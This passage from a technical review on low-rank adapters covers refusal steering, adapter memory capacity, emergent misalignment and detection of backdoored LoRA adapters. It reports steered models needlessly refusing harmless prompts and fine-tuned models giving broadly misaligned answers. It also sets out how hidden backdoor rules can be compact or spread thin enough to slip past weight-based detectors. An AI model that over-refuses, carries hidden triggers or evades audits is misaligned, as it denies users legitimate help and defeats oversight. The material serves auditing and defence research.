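| Qwen2.5 7B | 21% | 100% | 97% | 77.6 | 19.7 | 75.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% | 99% | 98% | 63.8 | 2.4 | 62.4 |

Both methods push along r, so the large difference in utility comes from the condition. A proportional push can also act like a switch as λ rises. On prompts from one attack that scrambles the text of a request, Llama refused none at λ = 0.3, 2 percent at 0.4, 49 percent at 0.45 and 99 percent at 0.5. A test at four fifths of the normal strength (λ = 0.4) would have shown almost none of the change's effect on those prompts.

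### How far the protection extends

AlphaSteer's constraint covers only prompts that resemble its harmless sample. Sheng and colleagues measured this resemblance as the share of a new state's squared length that lies in the protected 40 percent of directions. For harmless test prompts in Llama, the average share in each layer was between 0.96 and 0.99. A state with a share of 0.96 can still have a cosine of 0.2 with a direction outside the protected set, because the remaining share is 0.04, or 0.2².

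A smaller sample protected much less. With 14,000 harmless prompts, Llama answered 91 percent of the harmless questions that look harmful. That fell to 58 percent with 3,000 prompts and 48 percent with 1,000. A thousand hidden states span at most 1,000 of the 4,096 dimensions, so every direction the method treated as null really was null for the smallest sample. The change therefore had exactly no effect on the recorded states, and testing on them would not have revealed that the model refused about half of the new harmless questions.

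When Sheng and colleagues removed all the mathematics from the sample, the average coverage of mathematics prompts fell only from 0.97 to 0.92. Llama's scores on the two sets of problems did not fall, and Qwen2.5's fell by 1 and 4 points. Prompts on different subjects can evidently share most of their directions, so topic labels are a poor guide to what a test set covers.

An outside evaluation found more side effects. For *PatchBench*, Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) collected 50 harmful requests that each model had answered, then wrote 19 variants of each request and 10 harmless prompts that shared its wording or structure. They tested AlphaSteer and three other methods, including CAST, which applies a refusal vector when the hidden state's cosine with a condition vector crosses a threshold. The table shows changes in percentage points from the unsteered model.

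| Method and model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaSteer, Qwen2.5 3B | +52.4 | −4.4 | −4.9 |
| AlphaSteer, Mistral 7B | +41.0 | −3.4 | −10.3 |
| AlphaSteer, Llama 3.1 8B | +56.5 | −23.3 | −2.5 |
| AlphaSteer, Gemma 3 4B | +47.6 | −4.0 | −10.2 |
| CAST, Llama 3.1 8B | +50.3 | −26.3 | −0.1 |
| CAST, Gemma 3 4B | +40.3 | −22.0 | −0.5 |

CAST made Llama refuse a quarter more of the harmless neighbours of harmful requests, but barely changed its MMLU score. AlphaSteer showed the opposite pattern in Mistral and Gemma, where MMLU fell by 10 points but responses to the neighbours barely changed. In Llama, AlphaSteer's needless refusals were mostly of prompts with the same structure as a harmful request, and much less often of prompts that shared its words.

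In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, CAST's own condition also misfired, but on mathematics problems, which nobody had intended it to respond to. All three models scored zero on both sets of problems. In Llama, where they examined the cause, most of the problems had cosines with the condition vector that fell on the harmful side of the threshold.

Later defences also steer conditionally. *Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the same null-space constraint to models that also take images as input. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers only when the model's internal state already leans towards refusal, and guides the answer towards a constructive alternative.

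### Choosing inputs that widen a test

More tests of the same kind add little. The number of tests only multiplies the coverage bound, while the dimension and the threshold are in the exponent. If the test inputs hardly vary along w, ten times as many similar inputs will hardly vary along it either. A clean result on 10,000 everyday questions is therefore good evidence about everyday questions but weak evidence about prompts in another format, in a rare language or full of unusual terms.

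A tester can check a test set's coverage before running any behavioural test. Using the method of Sheng and colleagues, the tester finds the main directions of the test set's hidden states, then measures how much of the squared length of a new input's hidden state lies within them. Inputs with low coverage are worth adding to the test set. This requires only the base model and no knowledge of the file.

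A tester can search more directly for the condition that triggers the behaviour when given a rank-one file, because the file's weights contain w. The tester can compute w·x for every token in a large collection of text, which takes far less computation than generating answers, and then run the model on the passages with the largest positive and negative values. The tester doesn't have to guess the condition, as long as some text in the collection meets it.

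## How much information and behaviour a small adapter holds

Searching along w can show when a rank-one change acts, but not how much it can make the model output. That depends partly on how many bits training can store in the adapter's weights. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured this capacity by training adapters to memorise random data.

### Measuring memory with random tokens

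Because a model can predict much of any ordinary text, Tan and colleagues used sequences of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from 2,048 possibilities. Each token carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, so a sequence carries 704 bits, and no sequence helps to predict another. As in the tests of text stored in input vectors, what counts is the saving in the bits needed to specify a sequence x, to which the model gives the probability p(x):

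m(x) = max(0, 704 + log₂ p(x))

Tan and colleagues trained adapters on sets of different sizes, added up m(x) over each set and took the largest total as the capacity. A small set cannot fill an adapter, but beyond a certain set size the total hardly rises. One rank-16 adapter stored about 620,000 bits from either 2,048 or 4,096 sequences, and 653,000 from 8,192. The saving on sequences outside the training set stayed below 0.25 bits each, so the stored bits described the training data.

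The table shows the results for a small model with 2.2 million weights after 256,000 training steps.

| What training changed | Trained numbers | Bits stored per number |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 2,215,488 | 3.95 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 16 | 196,608 | 3.40 |
| LoRA on MLP matrices, rank 5 | 38,400 | 3.06 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 3 | 36,864 | 2.99 |
| LoRA on all matrices, rank 1 | 12,288 | 2.39 |
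| LoRA on attention matrices, rank 8 | 36,864 | 2.03 |
| 190 input vectors (prompt tuning) | 36,480 | 0.19 |

These figures are lower bounds, since storage was still growing by 2 to 7 percent with each doubling of training time. The measure also excludes partial learning. Before adapter training, Qwen2.5 0.5B needs 1,068 bits to encode an average random sequence, 364 more than the sequence contains, because the model assigns higher probability to ordinary text. An adapter must remove this excess before any of its learning counts.

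In that larger model, a rank-one adapter on every linear layer stored 2.22 bits per number after 16,000 steps and 2.53 after 64,000. In Qwen2.5 1.5B, the largest model tested, the figure was 2.00 after 16,000 steps.

### Rank, placement and the frozen model

Higher-rank adapters stored more information per trained parameter. A rank-16 adapter has 16 times as many trained parameters as a rank-1 adapter but stored about 23 times as much information.

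The choice of which matrices to adapt mattered even more. MLP matrices, unlike attention matrices, process each token separately. At nearly the same size, the MLP adapter stored 1.5 times as much as the attention adapter. In Qwen2.5 0.5B it stored more than four times as much, 2.27 bits per number against 0.53, although attention adapters in that model were sensitive to the learning rate and stored nothing at a higher one. Tan and colleagues point out that an MLP adapter directly changes the hidden state from which the model predicts the next token, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier tokens.

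Pretraining the frozen model did not help the adapter store random data. On a copy with random weights, a rank-16 adapter stored only 0.71 bits per parameter, because the model's output scores were too small to give any token a probability above about 2 percent. When training also adjusted one parameter that multiplied all the scores, storage rose to 3.23 bits, compared with 2.96 for a pretrained model with the same extra parameter.

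The 190 input vectors stored about 6,900 bits, or 36 bits per vector. One input vector made Llama 3.1 8B reproduce random words with a gain of about 1.1 bits per number. Llama was far larger than the model used with the 190 vectors, and each of its vectors stored only one text. The 190 vectors were shared across 64 sequences, so the smaller model also had to identify which sequence to continue from the opening tokens. The prompt-tuning figure comes from a single run and may reflect this task more than input vectors in general.

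### The capacity of one matrix and of a whole adapter

A rank-one change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 8,192 numbers. At 2.0 to 2.4 bits each, they hold about 16,400 to 19,700 bits, or 2 to 2.5 KB, which is a little less than a page of plain text. This is 12 to 15 percent of the file's size when each number is stored in 16 bits. A single input vector supplied 4,866 bits to Llama 3.1 8B, so the rank-one change holds three to four times as much with only twice as many numbers.

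This estimate may be too high for a change to one matrix, because the measured adapters spread their numbers over many matrices. Square matrices in models of this width also usually belong to attention, and the attention adapter in Qwen2.5 0.5B held 0.53 bits per number. At that rate, the capacity would be only about 4,300 bits.

A typical shared adapter is much larger. At rank 16 on all linear layers of a 7-billion-parameter model, it has about 40 million parameters. Tan and colleagues estimate that these could hold about 80 million bits, or 10 MB, at 2 bits per parameter. At the 3.4 bits per parameter of their small rank-16 adapter, the total would be 17 MB. Nobody has measured a model of that size, but even 10 MB is enough for ten million characters of plain text, and the model's knowledge of language might let the adapter hold more.

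### Why reinforcement learning stored no secrets

These capacities come from training adapters only to store data. To see how much ordinary fine-tuning stores, Tan and colleagues trained a rank-4 adapter on Qwen2.5 0.5B Instruct with supervised fine-tuning and with GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning makes a given answer more likely, token by token. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and training makes the rewarded ones more likely.

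The task was to read a field from a made-up personnel record in the prompt. The researchers mixed in questions such as "What is the code of user80400?", whose answers appeared only as training targets. Some answers were two-digit codes (6.6 bits each) and others were eight-digit numbers (26.4 bits each).

Supervised training and GRPO both reached 100 percent accuracy on the reading task. Supervised training also stored 92 percent of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60 percent of those in the eight-digit ones, while GRPO stored none of either. Repetition increased the amount stored, from 4.5 bits for an eight-digit secret that appeared once in the training set to 23.8 bits for one that appeared sixteen times.

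GRPO learns about an answer only when the model happens to write it. The reward was 1 if the model's first line began with the right answer and 0 otherwise, so a run of wrong guesses gave no hint of the right answer. For a two-digit code planted 64 times, the model wrote 1,536 answers during training, and at most ten were right. The bits needed to specify such a code fell only from 9.1 to 8.9, which is still more than a uniform guess between codes would need, so nothing counted as stored. The model never wrote any of the eight-digit numbers.

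Reinforcement learning did store details of answers that the model often produced. On three-digit addition, where the model already got 77 percent right, supervised training and GRPO both raised accuracy to about 94 to 96 percent. Compared with adapters trained on other sums, supervised training stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples, and GRPO stored about 57. A different reward, such as partial credit for each correct digit, might also let GRPO learn a secret piece by piece. An adapter trained with reinforcement learning is therefore less likely to contain a stored password, but it could still contain one.

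### Reasoning trained with 13 numbers

Adapters may have room for millions of bits, but changing a model's behaviour can take very few. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on mathematics problems by adjusting only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes at 16 bits each.

Ordinary LoRA cannot be so small, because even rank one needs thousands of numbers per matrix. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each matrix W by

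ΔW = UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V describe the few directions along which W acts most strongly, and anyone with the base model can compute them. The Pᵢ are small random matrices that stay fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁ to vᵤ, which many matrices can share, but the change still affects every adapted matrix. The 26 bytes only select one change from a small family, and reconstructing that change also requires the base model and the Pᵢ.

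On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 76 to 91 percent by training 13 parameters, and to 95 percent with 120. Supervised training with the same parameter counts reached only 83 and 84 percent. Morris and colleagues also cite a GSM8K score of 88.2 percent from an earlier study for the same model before this training, so some of the 15-point gain with 13 parameters may come from learning the expected answer format.

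Six harder mathematics tests give stronger evidence. Average accuracy was 40.3 percent without training, 50.1 percent after training 13 parameters, 53.2 percent after training 196, and 55.2 percent after full fine-tuning. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from full fine-tuning, and training 196 produced 87 percent.

Morris and colleagues attribute the advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training to the smaller amount of information the adapter has to store. A right-or-wrong reward supplies at most one bit per answer. Supervised training penalises the model for every token that differs from the example solution, including wording unrelated to the mathematics, and a tiny adapter doesn't have the capacity to store all of this information.

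They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and only had to change its style, for example by writing longer solutions. Differences between models fit this account. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. Qwen may have seen similar problems in pretraining, which would have left it less to learn. The results cover only mathematics, so they don't show that every skill can be improved by training so few parameters.

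The rank-one adapter for Qwen2.5 32B from the previous section is much larger than its rank suggests. It adapts 448 matrices and contains about 8 million numbers, which can store roughly 17 million bits at 2 bits per number. It was trained on 1,000 worked solutions from another model, DeepSeek R1.

| Test | Original model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of gain recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
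| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The first share is a rough estimate, since ten points on AIME is about three problems. When *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* removed all the attention changes, the model still did better than the original. Removing all the MLP changes hurt performance much more. The paper also tried steering the model with single directions from the adapter, but the results were inconclusive and required pushes more than 50 times the normal size. The reasoning gain seems to depend on many small changes acting together, even though each has only one direction.

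### Storing a behaviour and selecting one

Both results make sense if training mostly selects behaviour that the model can already produce. An adapter needs only log₂ N bits to select one of N behaviours the model already has, so choosing one of a million takes about 20 bits. To store something new, the adapter must contain the information itself. A random eight-digit number takes 26.4 bits, however capable the model is.

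Many hidden behaviours would only require the adapter to select from what the model already knows. Suppose a model can recognise 7,000 rare diseases and knows 10,000 brands of medicine. There are then 70 million possible rules that recommend one brand whenever a user describes one disease, so specifying one of them takes about 26 bits. That is no more than an eight-digit secret takes, and a rank-one change to one matrix could hold hundreds of times as much. Training would probably not find so compact a form, but the calculation shows that limiting the size of shared files cannot exclude such rules.

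The distinction also affects what an auditor can expect to find. An adapter that stores a long text or a customer list must contain many bits, and the text will be new to the base model. But an adapter may contain almost no information specific to a behaviour if it only selects that behaviour, because the base model already contains the rest of what is needed to produce it.

### What arbitrary rules cost

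The number of bits in an adapter limits how many unrelated rules it can contain. Adler and Shavit (2024) prove a lower bound in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that begins with a counting argument. If a fixed network's behaviour depends only on a string of parameters, each different task needs a different string, because the same string would produce the same behaviour. A network that can perform any of N different tasks therefore needs at least N strings, some of which must be at least about log₂ N bits long.

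Their main example is a list of rules, each of which turns on one output when two particular input features are both active. With 1,000 input features there are 499,500 pairs. Choosing a pair for each of 1,000 outputs takes about

1,000 × log₂ 499,500 ≈ 18,900 bits

or 19 bits per rule. In general, m arbitrary rules over a similar number of features need on the order of m log m bits. Adler and Shavit show by a longer argument that the requirement grows at the same rate even if the network may make some errors.

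The counting argument holds however the fixed part works, so it also applies when the fixed part is a frozen model and the parameter string is an adapter. A rank-one change to one matrix has 16,400 to 19,700 bits, so it could specify at most about 870 to 1,040 of these rules. In practice the number must be far lower, because the change takes only one measurement of its input. A rank-16 adapter has 80 million bits, so it could specify at most about two million rules over a million features, at 39 bits each.

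Representing features takes less information than storing rules, because nearly perpendicular directions can be fixed in advance without choosing how the features relate to one another. Rules do contain such choices, and the parameters must record each one. A network with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers has on the order of n² parameters, which gives the limit of n²/log n outputs mentioned earlier, up to a constant factor. Adler and Shavit also give a construction that comes close to this limit when only a few inputs are active at once.

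The bound hardly constrains a single hidden rule, which takes only a few dozen bits. Rules with a common pattern don't necessarily need many bits either. For example, if the model already has a feature for the sea, answering in verse whenever a prompt contains any of 500 words for the sea could take about as few bits as one rule. As Shi and colleagues stress, the result applies to networks that can compute every task in a specified family, so a particular task may need far fewer bits. The result also doesn't show that training can find the rules that the available bits could encode.

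The limit on neurons also depends on inputs and outputs sharing the layer's n dimensions. Adler and Shavit note that an earlier construction, which gives each input and output its own dimension, needs fewer neurons than their bound. The count of parameter bits does not depend on this sharing.

### Broad misalignment from rank-one adapters

Training can also select a behaviour that nobody asked for. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write code with security flaws and found that the models gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), Turner and colleagues produced the same effect later in 2025 with a single rank-one adapter.

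Rao and colleagues repeated that setup on Qwen2.5 14B Instruct with 6,000 examples of risky financial advice. They asked the model eight harmless questions 50 times each, and the share of misaligned answers rose sharply as the adapter was trained. The model's responses to a standard set of harmful requests stayed largely unchanged, so an auditor who tested only refusals could miss the problem.

Part of what looked like a change in values depended on superficial features of the data. Training on about 40 examples of safe advice at first seemed to realign the model and protect it from further bad training, but the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, bad training could misalign the model again.

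*Emergent Misalignment on a Budget* (2025) found that adapting a single layer can also cause broad misalignment. The example it shows uses a rank-32 adapter. All of the paper's adapters made the model less coherent, which a general quality check might detect.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) measured the effect of rank in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained Qwen2.5 32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code and collected 800 answers at each rank to the same kind of unrelated questions.

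| LoRA rank | Broadly misaligned answers | Misaligned share of prose answers | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 93% |

The smallest adapter had the largest undeclared effect. In a separate comparison, only 0.3 percent of answers were misaligned after full fine-tuning on the same code.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter lacks the capacity to learn a special solution for insecure code, so it strengthens an existing "persona" direction in the model that happens to help with the task. The cosine similarity between the change in hidden states and this direction was 0.17 at rank 1, 0.05 at rank 64 and −0.10 after full fine-tuning.

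A shortage of bits is unlikely to be the cause, though. At 2 bits per parameter, a rank-one adapter on all the linear layers of this model could store about 2,800 bits per training example. The restriction to one direction per matrix, or a difference in how training proceeds at low rank, seems a better explanation.

The pattern also does not appear in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, where misalignment stayed at or below about 2 percent at every rank. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made 22 percent of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers misaligned, so high capacity does not prevent misalignment when the training data are openly harmful.

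### Overlapping features and distance from the training data

Superposition could explain why training on a narrow task changes a model's behaviour more broadly. Training that strengthens a feature for careless advice also strengthens one for harmful intent if their directions overlap. Random directions overlap too little for this, so the two features would have to be much closer than chance. Drake and Eberstadt cite a 2026 study by Minegishi and colleagues, which found that the proximity of features predicts whether broad misalignment emerges.

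Some of this overlap exists before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) ran identical answers through an unmodified Qwen2.5 14B Instruct twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as cautious. The differences between the hidden states gave a four-dimensional subspace for each of four subjects, including medicine and code. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, the four subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

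Nadaf then removed the shared subspace from the hidden states throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Misaligned answers fell from 27.7 percent to zero, while removing a random subspace made no difference. Adding the shared subspace to the untouched model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. This is the clearest evidence for selection, because the model had received no bad training. The removal result is harder to interpret, because removing the subspace also prevented the model from learning the narrow behaviour.

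Drake and Eberstadt got the opposite result. When they steered a model away from their persona direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, misalignment rose from about 24 to 50 percent. The two experiments don't contradict each other, because Drake and Eberstadt removed one direction instead of a subspace and changed all the weights. But their result shows that blocking a known direction doesn't reliably prevent misalignment.

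Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a general misalignment direction exists. In their Olmo model, the directions extracted after training on medical and on financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for the medical and insecure-code directions. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made it more misaligned. Rewriting the same training content from advice into code, or the reverse, cut misalignment by about half on average.

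One paper proposes that the effect of fine-tuning on a model's answers depends on how close the prompt is to the training data. It measures the distance between each prompt's hidden state in the original model and the average hidden state of the training prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between this distance and the harmfulness of the fine-tuned model's answers averaged −0.73. Averaging the scores over small groups of prompts and choosing the best layer probably strengthened the correlation, but the correlation for the original models was only −0.07.

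This account and the one from overlapping features can both be true. Overlap would determine which behaviours training strengthens, and distance would determine how strongly each prompt evokes them. A rank-one change would behave this way if its w pointed towards the training data.

Distance is the easier of the two for a tester to use, because it requires only the base model and a rough idea of the training data. If the label is "financial advice", the harmless questions that reveal the most are likely to be other requests for advice, for example about health or family. Requests for a translation or a short fact would probably reveal less.

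## Inspecting an adapter's weights for hidden behaviour

Choosing good test prompts still requires some idea of what an adapter's training data contained. An auditor who reads the weights doesn't need this knowledge, because a low-rank adapter's weights fully specify the directions it responds to and the directions in which it can push activations.

### What the list of directions contains

A rank-16 adapter adds 16 terms of the form b(a·x) to the output of each matrix it changes, where x is the matrix's input, a is an input direction and b is an output direction. Qwen2.5 1.5B has 28 layers with seven adaptable matrices each, so an adapter for all 196 matrices has 3,136 pairs of directions. Full fine-tuning gives no such short list, because its weight change can respond to every input direction and alter the output in every direction.

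Only one direction in each pair lies in the hidden state. Five of the seven matrices in a layer read the hidden state and send their results to the attention heads or the MLP neurons. The other two write the layer's results back into it. An auditor can therefore compare 2,240 input directions and 896 output directions with known features, and can project out a known direction such as the one for refusal.

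The list does not show what the directions mean, partly because it is not unique. For any invertible 16 × 16 matrix R,

BA = (BR)(R⁻¹A)

so two files with quite different columns and rows can produce exactly the same model. Suppose a rank-two adapter pushes towards verse (b₁) when a prompt mentions the sea (a₁), and towards French (b₂) when it mentions France (a₂). The same change can also take the form

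b₁(a₁·x − a₂·x) + (b₁ + b₂)(a₂·x)

In this version, the first term cancels the French verse, so an auditor who read it term by term would wrongly conclude that mentioning France makes the model write French verse. The file fixes only the space that the input directions span and the space that the output directions span. Rank-one changes are an exception because R is a single number, so each direction is fixed up to its scale. An auditor can therefore search directly for text that matches the w of a rank-one file.

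The usual way to choose one version is the singular value decomposition. It writes the delta as a sum of pairs, each with an input direction, an output direction and a strength called its singular value. The input directions are all perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions. But behaviours need not be perpendicular. If the verse and French directions have a cosine of 0.5, and the two rules are equally strong with perpendicular conditions, the strongest output direction lies midway between verse and French, with a cosine of 0.87 to each. The second output direction lies along the difference between them, so neither matches a behaviour.

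Superposition adds to the problem, since even a direction that matches one behaviour overlaps slightly with many unrelated features. However, the singular values and the length of BAx for a given input x are unambiguous, because they are the same for every choice of R.

### Detectors trained on examples

Most detectors look for a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular word, phrase or subject, called the trigger. For *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) assembled 450 clean adapters and 150 backdoored ones for each of three models. All had rank 16 and changed the four attention matrices of one late layer. The clean adapters were trained on ordinary datasets for tasks such as following instructions, answering questions and writing code. The trigger was a rare token for half of the backdoored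 adapters and a short phrase for the rest.

The team computed five statistics for the delta of each of the four matrices, which gave 20 numbers per adapter, and fitted a logistic regression to 500 of the adapters. The table shows the AUC for each statistic alone, averaged over the four matrices. AUC is the chance that a random backdoored adapter ranks above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

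| Statistic | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest singular value | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| Overall size (Frobenius norm) | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Largest singular value as a share of the total | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Entropy (how evenly the singular values are spread) | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| Kurtosis (how far a few entries stand out) | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.79 |

Using all 20 numbers, the detector correctly classified all of the remaining 50 clean and 50 backdoored adapters for every model. Zero false alarms among 50 clean adapters is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 6 percent. Even at a rate of 1 percent, the detector would wrongly flag 1,000 adapters on a site with 100,000 clean ones. The test adapters also used the same two triggers as the calibration set, so the result does not show that the detector would recognise a new kind of backdoor.

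Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, separated backdoored adapters from clean ones with an even simpler statistic. The adapters changed all 196 matrices of Qwen2.5 1.5B, and their declared task was to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack a chatbot. Lelle divided the norm of each BA by the square root of its number of entries and took the standard deviation of the 196 results. The standard deviation was between 1.024 and 1.052 × 10⁻⁴ for the four clean adapters and between 1.062 and 1.119 × 10⁻⁴ for the 30 backdoored ones.

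The result did not carry over well to other models.

| Model | Clean and backdoored adapters | AUC of this statistic | AUC of the best statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, rank 8 | 3 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, rank 16 | 4 and 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, rank 32 | 3 and 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, rank 16 | 3 and 3 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, rank 16 | 4 and 19 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

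The perfect scores from six adapters are weak evidence. A useless statistic has a one in ten chance of perfectly separating three adapters from three others, in either direction, and Lelle tried 19 statistics. Chance is very unlikely to separate 4 adapters from 30, so the difference in the rank-16 Qwen adapters is almost certainly real. But the threshold that separates them works only at rank 16. It missed every backdoored adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32.

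### Hidden behaviour or different training

The two studies disagree about which property of the weight change best reveals a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the size of the change helped little and that its concentration helped much more. In Lelle's adapters, size was the best indicator, while most measures of concentration had AUCs between 0.52 and 0.64. Both results may be right, since the studies adapted different matrices for different tasks. But a signature that varies this much with the setup could well be a by-product of training.

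Lelle's data support that suspicion. Three adapters had only 3, 5 or 10 backdoor examples in their training data and never acquired a working backdoor. The trigger changed at most 1.7 percent of their answers on prompts it was meant to affect. Yet their scores on the weight statistic were 1.060, 1.101 and 1.113 × 10⁻⁴, all above the highest score for a clean adapter, so the statistic was responding to the unusual training examples rather than to a working backdoor.

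In the 7-billion-parameter model, the random seed used for training affected the statistic more than the backdoor did. The statistic varied by at most 2.7 × 10⁻⁶ across all amounts of backdoor data when the seed was fixed, and by up to 6.4 × 10⁻⁶ across seeds when the amount of backdoor data was fixed. More clean adapters would not fix this, because the statistic's ranges for clean and backdoored adapters overlap almost completely.

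Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues looked for a more direct sign of the behaviour. In Llama, they took the strongest output direction of one matrix and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. When 5 percent of the training examples contained the trigger, the word the backdoor made the model write ranked fifth on average. At 1 percent, it was almost always missing from the list. The detector classified every test adapter correctly, including those trained at 1 percent, so it must often have relied on something other than a readable trace of the behaviour.

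The clean adapters in both studies were trained on data without the trigger. A better comparison would use adapters trained on the same prompts as the backdoored ones, trigger included, but with ordinary answers. If those adapters scored as high as the backdoored ones, the detector would be responding to the unusual prompts.

### Probing with phrases and with new adapters

Lelle also tested a detector that runs the model. It puts each of 21 phrases in front of known hijacking attempts and measures how often the adapter classifies them as harmless. Its two scores are the average of that rate over all the phrases and how far the most effective phrase exceeds that average.

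The trigger was a citation of one internet standard. Both scores separated the 34 adapters perfectly when the trigger was removed from the 21 phrases but similar citations were left in. Removing the similar citations too lowered the AUCs to 0.91 and 0.93, and the detector then caught 25 or 26 of the 30 backdoored adapters without a false alarm.

The probes worked because inputs other than the exact trigger also activated the backdoor. In the adapter with the most backdoor data, citations of other standards in the same series activated it 96 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for similar citations from other organisations. Llama 3.2 1B instead responded mainly to "per", the trigger's first word, even in front of unrelated phrases. These wider effects are undeclared too, and the maker may not know about them.

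The probe thresholds carried over better than the weight statistic did. Without adjustment, they correctly classified all seven of the 7-billion-parameter adapters that Lelle probed and all four Llama ones. A longer trigger made of common words was harder to detect. When no probe was related to the trigger, the most effective phrase scored 0.029 on a clean adapter and between 0.019 and 0.031 on three backdoored ones. Probing therefore requires some probe to come close enough to the trigger condition, a weakness it shares with any finite test set.

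In *LoRA as Oracle*, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use new adapters to test a suspect image classifier for a backdoor. They fit one adapter to each class the classifier can output, then measure each adapter's size relative to the original weights and its cosine similarity with them, treating each matrix as one long vector. If a backdoor already provides a shortcut to a class, fitting that class should take only a small change in a direction the weights already support. The class with the highest cosine similarity and the smallest change, on a standardised scale, is the suspected target.

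The method fits each class twice, once to real images and once to images generated from the classifier. In tests on 89 backdoored classifiers, the two versions gave the same class 70 percent of the time, and that class was the target in 98 percent of those cases. When the results differed, a shortlist of about two classes contained the target 63 percent of the time. These figures measure how well the method finds the target in a classifier known to have a backdoor, not how well it tells clean classifiers from backdoored ones. The method would also be hard to apply to a language model, which has no short list of possible answers to check.

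### When a component stands out from noise

After full fine-tuning, the change in a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix generally has 4,096 nonzero singular values. A hidden rule might account for one of them, while much of the rest resembles noise. Random matrix theory predicts how strong the rule's component must be to stand out from that noise.

Suppose the delta is s u wᵀ plus noise, where u and w have length 1 and the noise entries are independent with standard deviation τ. For a large n × n matrix, the largest singular value of the noise alone is close to 2τ√n. With τ = 0.0001 and n = 4,096, that is 2 × 0.0001 × 64, or 0.0128. If s is greater than τ√n, or 0.0064, the component produces a separate singular value of

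s + τ²n/s

This expression is smallest at s = τ√n, where it equals 2τ√n, so the separate singular value first appears at the edge of the noise. A component weaker than 0.0064 produces no separate singular value. Above this threshold, the squared cosine between the strongest singular direction and the true direction u is 1 − τ²n/s².

| Strength s | Largest singular value | Cosine of its direction with u |
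|---|---|---|
| 0.0060 | 0.0128 | About 0 |
| 0.0070 | 0.0129 | 0.41 |
| 0.0096 | 0.0139 | 0.75 |
| 0.0128 | 0.0160 | 0.87 |
| 0.1500 | 0.1503 | 0.999 |

Detecting a component is therefore easier than recovering its direction. At a strength of 0.0096, an outlying singular value shows that a component is present, but almost half of the squared length of the corresponding singular vector is noise.

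A single strong rule is unlikely to go undetected. The rank-one change discussed earlier pushed an aligned input of length 100 by 15, so its strength was 0.15, or 23 times the threshold. A component just below the threshold could push the same input by only 0.64.

However, several weak components can add up. If 24 matrices each contained a component of strength 0.00625 with the same output direction, and their inputs were all aligned, the total push would again be 15, but no matrix would have an outlying singular value. An auditor could still find the shared direction by placing the 24 deltas side by side in one 4,096 by 98,304 matrix. The components' combined strength there is 0.031, which produces a singular value of 0.045, while the noise reaches only 0.038. This works only if the output directions agree, but if they didn't, the total push would be less than 15.

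Real deltas contain more than a single component plus noise, because training for the declared effect also produces large singular values. A hidden component can therefore be far above the noise and still rank behind hundreds of harmless ones. An auditor can use the threshold to determine when this method cannot detect a component, but not to decide which of the visible components to worry about.

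### Monitoring a model through its largest changes

One way to choose is to see which inputs activate each component. In *Watch the Weights*, Zhong and Raghunathan (2025) compute the 20 strongest output directions of the delta for each of the two matrices per layer that write to the hidden state. They then run the model on ordinary conversations and record the lowest and highest cosine between its hidden states and each direction. They flag a new conversation if any token's cosine with a direction falls outside the range recorded for that direction.

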